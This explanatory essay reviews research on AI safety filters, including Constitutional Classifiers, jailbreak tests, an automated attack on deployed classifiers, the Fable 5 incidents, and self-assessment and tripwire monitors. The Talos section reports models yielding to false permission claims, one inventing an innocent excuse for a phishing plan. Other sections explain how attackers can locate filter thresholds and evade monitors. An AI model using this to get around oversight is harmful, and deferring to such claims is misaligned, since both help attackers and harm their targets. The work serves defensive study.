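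Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could search that version for weaknesses. It also gave participants an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find that out.

### A second look at suspicious conversations

Later testing showed that the first version, which judged prompts and answers separately, could miss harm that was visible only when the two were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the prompt. This made the filter harder to beat but 50% more expensive to run.

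They reduced the compute needed by splitting the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one. Since the first stage can't refuse a request by itself, its threshold can be low without annoying users. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the language model produces internally while writing its answer. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe needs almost no extra compute.

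In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which combined its own score with the probe's. The system would have refused 0.05% of all requests, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 that the probe flagged.

The table shows four versions. A "serious failure" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

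| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious failures | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% fall in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the rate fell by about a third, and it is slightly higher than the rates of the two versions before it.

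The gain in robustness is harder to judge because serious failures are rare. If the final version were exactly as weak as the first, and every attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would still have found at most one serious failure about 12% of the time. The language model behind the filter and some of the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

Results also depend on who tests the filter. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the third version in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

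Getting past a filter can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks of the kind that worked on the first version affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. This loss resembles the penalty for changing a message in Lowd and Meek's model. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that damage the answer even less.

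### Attacks that weren't aimed at the filter

Researchers often test jailbreaks on a model with no filter. In December 2025, Xin, Chen and colleagues measured how jailbreaks fare against filters in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They ran ten published attacks on seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and checked the results with six filters. An attack got past a filter only if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

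The first column of figures below is for one attack on an open model, Mistral 7B. Without a filter, this attack succeeded on 98% of the requests. The other columns are for requests with no jailbreak.

| Filter | Jailbreak attempts that got past | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 8% | 96% | 6% |
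| InjecGuard | 55% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 11% | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 1% | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard's low pass rate is worthless because it also flagged every harmless request. The other filters' false positive rates were high compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, but Xin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. Each harmless request, such as one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, shared a topic with a harmful one. Ordinary traffic contains few such requests. o3 was the best detector overall, but it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, which would be a lot for a busy chatbot.

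The ranking also changes with the attack. Another attack, aimed at GPT-4o, got 2% of its attempts past o3, 41% past OpenAI's moderation service and all past GradSafe. Xin and colleagues found that nearly every attack they tried could be detected by at least one filter. But an operator has to choose its filters before knowing which attacks will come, and using all six would block everything.

These results show that many published success rates exaggerate the danger to products with filters. We can learn little from them about attackers who work against the filter itself, because the attacks were mostly designed to defeat the model and didn't adjust to the filters' decisions. In the running example, this is like measuring how well a threshold of 0.5 works before anyone has reworded anything. Xin and colleagues also had a small query budget, so they couldn't try attacks that need a very large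 number of attempts.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported that an automated search defeated classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI using only their block-or-allow decisions. The search took about 660,000 queries for Anthropic and 800,000 for OpenAI, on accounts exempt from bans.

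### When the filter can change

The tests by Anthropic and by Xin and colleagues measured one version of a filter at a time, so they show roughly how much work it takes to beat a filter that doesn't change. Testers who found a universal jailbreak for the first version in Cunningham and colleagues' table reported spending an average of 27 hours on it. With an adaptive filter, it also matters whether the jailbreak would still work after the next update.

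Anthropic argued after its public demo that a live system would do better than the demo, because the company could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. This is plausible, since nobody got through all eight questions until the sixth day, and an update on the fifth might have undone much of the leading participants' progress. But the demo had no comparison group whose classifiers were updated during the week, so we can't tell from it how much difference updates would have made.

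The changes between the 2025 and 2026 versions are also a slow kind of adaptation. Testers found a weakness, engineers redesigned the filter to address it, and a new round of testing produced fewer serious failures per attempt. This is fair evidence that an operator can learn from attacks, but we can't infer from it what happens to an attacker who is halfway through a search when the filter changes, or to one who has learned to predict the changes.

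### Retuning Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, the model whose hidden safeguard caused the protests described earlier, also had visible filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic changed both filters within two months of the model's launch on June 9, 2026, and explained the changes publicly. According to SC Media, a security news site, the cybersecurity filter used the same two-stage design as the final version above.

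Anthropic had set this filter to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. The company calls these extra blocks a "safety margin", and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it explains that a minor jailbreak will get requests in this margin through, but not dangerous ones. In the running example, where the threshold is 0.3, attackers who can lower scores by only 0.1 can get requests through if they originally scored between 0.3 and 0.4, and all of those are harmless. If attackers can lower scores by 0.25, they also get 10% of harmful requests through.

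SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards. When prompted by the researchers, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

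Anthropic maintained that the Amazon technique had exposed nothing dangerous. Eight other models, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the tradeoff was a good one. The 99% figure covers only one known technique and doesn't show how the classifier would handle a variation by someone who had seen the original fail. Anthropic also had time that filter operators rarely get. Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days, so nobody could use the model or exploit the weakness during that period.

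After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity filter was meant to block. The list included writing malware and penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The filter was supposed to allow ordinary debugging. It would still block "a large fraction" of the low-risk tasks in between, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as part of its safety margin. Anthropic said that it could adjust this margin and might change the classifiers in response to feedback. Harmless users could now see which kinds of work to take elsewhere, while attackers could learn the categories but not the threshold from the list.

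The biology filter, by contrast, became less strict. At launch it had blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, the company said it had rewritten the filter's constitution to include detailed exemptions for many harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask about their symptoms or lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback.

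Anthropic retrained the classifier instead of only raising its threshold, so the new version could in principle let more harmless questions through without letting through more harmful ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no miss rate. If 100 biology questions a day used to cause a fallback and 15 do now, we can't tell from the 85% figure whether any of the other 85 were dangerous.

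More changes came with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also gives the 85% figure for medical and biology questions, probably meaning the August reduction, not a second one. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic said it had kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cybersecurity, but that the filter still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

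There is no public evidence that attackers exploited any of these changes. The Amazon report and the disputed jailbreak both came before the new cybersecurity classifier. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. This is only mildly reassuring, since successful attackers have little reason to publish, and outsiders can't compare how many attacks the filter missed before and after each update.

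The updates did give attackers some information. In June, Anthropic told Axios that it had started conservatively and was working to improve, so an attacker willing to wait could expect at least some of the blocking to ease. The August announcement named the subjects where it had eased. How much this helps attackers depends on whether the retrained classifier can tell a real medical question from a disguised one, and Anthropic has published no test of that.

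### What real attackers typed

The attackers in most of this research are researchers or people competing for a prize. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of real attackers. It used prompt logs from computers on which people were using AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini to write malicious software, run scams and look for vulnerabilities. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

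Talos found that most of the time, the attacker simply said something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Some attackers also planned their operations around avoiding refusals, but Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

One operator used AI to send a fake privacy-policy update to huge lists of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model first objected that the recipients had never signed up, and called the plan close to phishing. The operator replied that they were former users of his website. The names of the mailing lists suggested otherwise, but the model dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for them. Gmail began to limit the messages because a fault in the operator's setup made them keep failing an authentication check.

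Claiming to have permission takes no effort, so the best rule in Hardt and colleagues' model would ignore such claims. How often an operator moves the threshold hardly matters against attackers who make them, because these attackers never look for the threshold.

Refusals sometimes held. When one user asked for help testing a company's systems, the model demanded written proof of authorization. Another model repeatedly resisted a man building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after writing the basic tool. He appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. When a model refused to help a third attacker, he switched to one with no safeguards, which did the work, so a stricter filter on the original model would not have stopped him.

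The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, so the most skilled attackers are probably missing. Talos doesn't report the share of all attempts in which claims of permission worked. It also uses "guardrails" for protections in general, so it's unclear how often a separate filter was involved or had recently been retuned. The logs are good evidence that attackers often don't need to search for a threshold, but they don't show how these attackers would behave if simple claims stopped working.

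Anthropic designed Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to block penetration testing even if the user claims to have permission, until the company has a better way to limit access to people it can trust. Users therefore gain nothing by lying about permission, but the filter also blocks security professionals who do have it.

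## Which defences let a filter adapt while revealing less?

The UK AI Security Institute needed hundreds of thousands of queries to defeat Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and it sent them from accounts that were exempt from bans. Ordinary attackers lose their accounts if they trip the filter too often, so an operator can make a search harder without changing the classifier. Operators can also look for signs of the search itself, make their responses harder to interpret, or collect evidence that attackers never see. When a filter has just changed its rule, these defences delay attackers from learning the new one, but they all have drawbacks for harmless users or the operator.

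### Limits on each account

Bursztein advised operators to give little feedback and delay it, limit how many tests an attacker can run, and combine several kinds of detector. Suppose an attacker needs 500,000 probes, the filter flags half of them, and the operator bans an account after 50 flags. The attacker collects 250,000 flags and loses 5,000 accounts, which cost $500 at 10 cents each or $50,000 at $10 each. Bursztein warned that limits on accounts create a market in them, so the price depends partly on the operator.

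Attackers can also search more cautiously. A probe with a 50% chance of being flagged can yield one bit of information, while a probe with a 10% chance yields at most 0.47 bits. A cautious attacker needs more probes but loses fewer accounts. The table assumes that the original 500,000 probes yield one bit each, that the attacker buys all the accounts at the start, and that the operator lets each account send 100 messages a day.

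| Share of probes flagged | Probes needed | Accounts lost | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,066,000 | 2,132 | 5 |
| 1% | 6,189,000 | 1,238 | 50 |

These are the best results an attacker could get, because a real search rarely gets the maximum information from every answer. They show why a ban works better with a daily limit, which slows down the patient attackers that a ban alone favours. If the operator retrains the filter every week, a 50-day search spans about seven updates, and the attacker has to relearn whatever those updates change.

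Harmless users collect flags too. Someone who sends 20 messages a day and has 1% of them flagged would reach 50 flags after 250 days. A security tester who sends as many messages but has 30% flagged would get there in just over eight days. If the operator let flags expire after a month, the first user would never have more than about six. But the tester would still lose the account, and the most cautious attacker in the table, who gets one flag a day, would never lose one.

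### Noticing the search

A limit on each account does little to stop an attacker who spreads the search over thousands of accounts. A filter that judges one message at a time can't detect the search either, because each probe may be harmless. The evidence is in the sequence of messages. For example, a draft that scores 0.625 isn't suspicious on its own, but it is if it follows near-copies that scored 0.5 and 0.75.

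*Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) reviews several defences that remember earlier queries. Some store each account's recent queries and look for close matches. This works only if the operator can reliably tell which queries come from the same person, and if attackers don't cooperate. Blacklight, a defence for image classifiers, avoids this problem by comparing compact fingerprints of queries from all accounts and rejecting any query that matches an earlier one. Other researchers then got around Blacklight with an attack called OARS, which used the rejections to work out what the defence would detect.

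An alarm can leak information as easily as a threshold can. In *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, a short workshop version of the same research, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues argue that a defence against this kind of search needs memory as well as a hardened model, so that it can treat two identical queries differently if one belongs to an attack. They argue that it also needs the freedom to answer with something other than its best guess, since an attacker who always gets truthful answers will eventually find the best evasion.

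*Adversarial Markov Games* models this as a contest between two programs. The attacker tries to make a classifier give an image a particular wrong label while changing the image as little as possible. It sees only the label the classifier returns. Most such attacks use fixed settings, but this attacker learns by trial and error how to adjust its search and its disguises together. The defender learns in the same way how to respond to a suspicious series of queries, and the game is zero-sum.

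The policy for answering adapts during the contest but the classifier doesn't change, so this kind of adaptation doesn't give attackers a series of different thresholds to compare.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested attacks and defences separately and then together. Defences that controlled their answers gave protection that a hardened model alone did not, but attackers who learned from those answers got past them, so the defence had to learn too. The researchers' attacks could beat the Blacklight defence even without its rejections to guide them, and their defence fully withstood the OARS attack.

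This is good evidence that operators should test a defence against attackers who learn, but weaker evidence that a learning defence stays ahead. The argument that such a defence reaches its best possible performance assumes the attacker has stopped changing. The experiments also used images, where a tiny change that people can't see counts as a success, whereas a spammer's message has to get through and still sell something.

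Misleading answers harm innocent people who look like attackers. Suppose one account in 1,000 is probing, and the monitor flags every one of them along with 1% of the others. It then flags about ten harmless accounts for each attacker. A newsletter writer who tests several drafts of the same email could easily be among them, and would have no way to tell a deliberate wrong answer from a fault.

### More responses than block or allow

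With ten harmless suspects for each attacker, a ban is too harsh. Websites already use milder responses at login, such as asking a suspicious visitor to enter a code from a text message. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Meta that learns which response to use for each account. They tested it against scraping, the automated collection of people's data from Instagram and Facebook.

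For each suspicious account, the system predicts what every available response would do to abuse and to normal use, compared with doing nothing. It then adds up the predictions. In the case of spam, the total would be

change in spam posts + *w* × legitimate posts blocked,

where *w* is the number of spam posts that do as much harm as one wrongly blocked post. Suppose *w* is 10. If disabling an account would prevent 30 spam posts but block 4 legitimate ones, the total is −30 + 40 = 10, which is worse than doing nothing. If a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that is hard for programs) would prevent 20 spam posts and block an average of 0.5 legitimate ones, the total is −15, so the system should choose the CAPTCHA.

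The predictions include some deliberate randomness, so the system keeps trying responses whose effects are uncertain. It retrains on the results every day, counting recent data more heavily. It can also adjust weights such as *w* to keep the expected harm to users within a set limit.

In live tests in 2023, Wilson and colleagues randomly split accounts flagged by Meta's detectors into two groups. Meta responded to one group using its existing rules and to the other using the new system. The table shows averages per account over two weeks, with scraping requests weighted by how much personal information they obtained.

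| Network | Accounts in each group | Scraping under existing rules | Scraping under new system | Change in scraping | Change in days active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 546,000 | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59% | +1.4% |
| Facebook | 495,000 | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% | −0.4% |

The 59% mostly reflects how crude Instagram's rules were. In Wilson and colleagues' example, the rule disabled any account whose score reached a threshold and did nothing to the rest. Facebook's rules also considered an account's age and history, and could send it through a recovery process instead of disabling it. The researchers had also spent less time tuning the new system for Facebook. An operator that already has sensible rules should probably expect something closer to 4.5%, at least at first.

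Wilson and colleagues report no harm to users, since neither the fall in days active on Facebook nor a 12% rise in bug reports on Instagram was statistically significant. But Meta had set its detectors so that about 90% of the accounts they flagged were automated. The averages therefore mostly reflect scrapers, and a scraper that keeps its account also adds to the days active. This makes the averages a poor measure of the effect on the minority of harmless users in each group.

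An earlier episode shows how the system can miss such harm. Wilson and colleagues saw signs that it was too strict with people who used Instagram in a phone's web browser. After they made the system weigh activity there separately, days active on that version rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%. They compared one week with another, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. They also acknowledge that some legitimate users are so active that they look automated, and that these users are too few to affect the overall figures.

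Scrapers adapted too. In spring 2023, Wilson and colleagues gave the system a new option on Instagram, a warning that users had to acknowledge before continuing. The warning reduced scraping by 15% in a controlled test, and the system chose it 13% of the time. A month later that share had fallen to 4%, because some scrapers had learned to get past the warning and resumed almost immediately. The system made this change without anyone rewriting a rule. It also stopped using an identity check within two days when a programming error left some users stuck in it.

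Varying the responses probably also makes probing less informative. A scraper who gets a CAPTCHA can't tell whether the score was slightly lower than last time, the weights have changed, or the CAPTCHA was part of an experiment. Wilson and colleagues didn't measure this effect, and their warning test shows that scrapers can study the responses instead of the score. A patient scraper could pause after every warning to train the system to treat warnings as effective.

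### Flags that attackers never see

An attacker can learn nothing directly from a flag that triggers no response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June 2026 to produce such flags. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence of explanation.

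The user doesn't see the assessments, and they don't become part of the conversation. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again, but the model has just processed it and the results are still in memory. The assessments add less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures are measured against the stronger classifier's flags, so they exclude harm that both miss. According to the report in 凤凰网, Claude learned the task from a more capable model, so it can miss the same things that model misses.

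A 1% false positive rate would be much too high for blocking. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 14 would be right. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety staff. If false flags were independent, an organization with 100 harmless conversations would have less than a one in ten million chance of getting ten false flags. In practice they aren't, because a security company asks similar questions all day. An administrator can deal with this by noting in the instruction which systems the company has permission to test.

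The system also did poorly as a live filter. 凤凰网 reports that blocking on the basis of self-assessment reduced attacks' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. It says this is because attackers can see at once what triggers a live filter and keep trying variations. Used in the background, the same assessments exposed misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one case they uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, all from one customer. In September they helped the company stop a group that was automating romance scams.

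O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that if a prompt has got the model to help, the same model may miss the problem a moment later. A small separate classifier understands less, but it is isolated from whatever influenced the main model. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't override, which seems sensible. Zhang and colleagues also present self-assessment as one layer among several. Unlike separate classifiers, self-assessment improves along with the model. In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, according to 凤凰网.

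Attackers eventually learn something, because the operator has to act on the flags at some point. Suppose an operator reviews flags every night and bans any account that has one. An attacker with one account can test one message a day, but an attacker with 31 accounts can test 31. If the scores of those messages divide the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal parts, the bans show which part contains the threshold. Repeating the test within that part the next night locates the threshold to within 0.001. A delay that discourages patient attackers, as in Haghtalab and colleagues' model, is therefore much weaker against a group with many accounts, unless the threshold moves in the meantime or the operator waits for several flags before banning an account.

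The main drawback of silent flags is that the person has already received the answer when the flag appears, and a single answer may be enough to do serious harm. Users who are wrongly flagged also can't object, because the decision is secret. The headline in 凤凰网 describes the whole system as covert surveillance.

### A second classifier as a tripwire

To get the independence that O'Shei misses, an operator can compare the filter's scores with another classifier's. An attacker who has tuned a prompt to fool one classifier may not have fooled the other, so a large gap between their scores is suspicious. If the system only records the gap, the attacker doesn't learn of it.

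Leong tested this with 49 harmful prompts that an automated attack had altered until a small open classifier scored them as safe. Llama Guard, used as the second classifier, caught 37 of them, and a different second classifier caught 46. In a related test, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of 49 attack prompts and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 harmless inputs a day would have about 70 false alarms daily. It would also have to score every input twice.

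The results were less encouraging when the attacker knew about the comparison. Such an attacker has to lower the filter's score while keeping it close to the other score. Leong found that the attack stalls when the gap between the scores reaches about 1/(2*λ*), where *λ* is the weight the attacker puts on keeping them together. If *λ* is 2 and both scores start at 0.95, an attacker who can move only the filter's score could lower it to about 0.70, a gap of 0.25.

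The comparison stopped the attacker on 14 of 20 prompts (70%) with one pair of models, but on only 30% with another. Because the sample is small, the true rate for the better pair could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. In a further test, the attacker could see the internals of two closely related models and got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. Attackers rarely have that much access to a commercial filter, but Leong still recommends the comparison only as a tripwire for attackers who aren't adapting to it.

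The comparison also caught only one of 50 prompts that both models already scored as harmful, because it relies on the models disagreeing. An operator therefore needs to act on high scores as well as on gaps between the two models' scores.

Leong found another weakness in second classifiers that reason before giving a score. If the operator sets too low a limit on how much text they can produce, they reach it before giving a score, and poorly written software may record the empty reply as an ordinary score. At a very tight limit, three leading models gave no valid scores in 100 attempts. OpenAI's o3 needed about two and a half times as much text to score attack prompts reliably as to score simple harmless ones, so the failures could be concentrated on attacks, where they do the most damage. An operator can avoid this by treating an empty reply as a failure of the monitor.

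### Alarms that trigger adaptation

An operator who changes the filter only when something has gone wrong gives attackers fewer changes to study. The operator could use Leong's shift monitor, which caught 86.8% of the shifts in constructed tests, to decide when a change is needed. But in those tests, the new kind of prompt replaced all the ordinary traffic at once.

A real attacker can go unnoticed among ordinary users. The monitor compares the shares of recent and older scores that fall below the same level, and looks for the level where they differ most. If attackers send 5% of the messages, they can change that difference by at most about 0.05. Two samples of 100 scores from identical traffic will differ by more than 0.19 about 5% of the time by chance, so the operator can't set the alarm low enough to detect the attack without constant false alarms. Larger samples would help, but they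 take longer to collect.

The monitor also needs adjusting for each filter. With one small classifier, it took about 24 inputs on average to detect a collection of known jailbreaks, but with Llama Guard it took 94 to detect prompts in Singlish, a mixture of English and other languages. Without recalibration, false alarms rose 5.4-fold on varied traffic, so an operator who expected one a month could get more than one a week.

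Leong also tested a system that adapts by itself after an alarm. It works out which labels are plausible for each input, instead of moving the threshold, and aims to include the right label 90% of the time. If both "harmful" and "harmless" are plausible, or neither is, it declines to decide. It sets how cautious to be using old labelled examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new traffic.

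For three of the four classifiers, this step failed without an error message. The new traffic was so easy to distinguish from the old that every old example got the same minimum weight, so the result took no account of how the traffic had changed. After the data used to compare examples was simplified, the system included the right label more often, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for another classifier, ShieldGemma. Leong measured this improvement on only one of the five kinds of shift.

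Automatic adaptation also gives attackers a new way to influence the filter. If they know that an alarm makes it retrain, they can set one off with harmless prompts in an unusual style and so choose when its rule changes. If the alarm only alerts a person, who checks the new examples before they enter the training data, attackers can waste that person's time but have less influence over what the filter learns.
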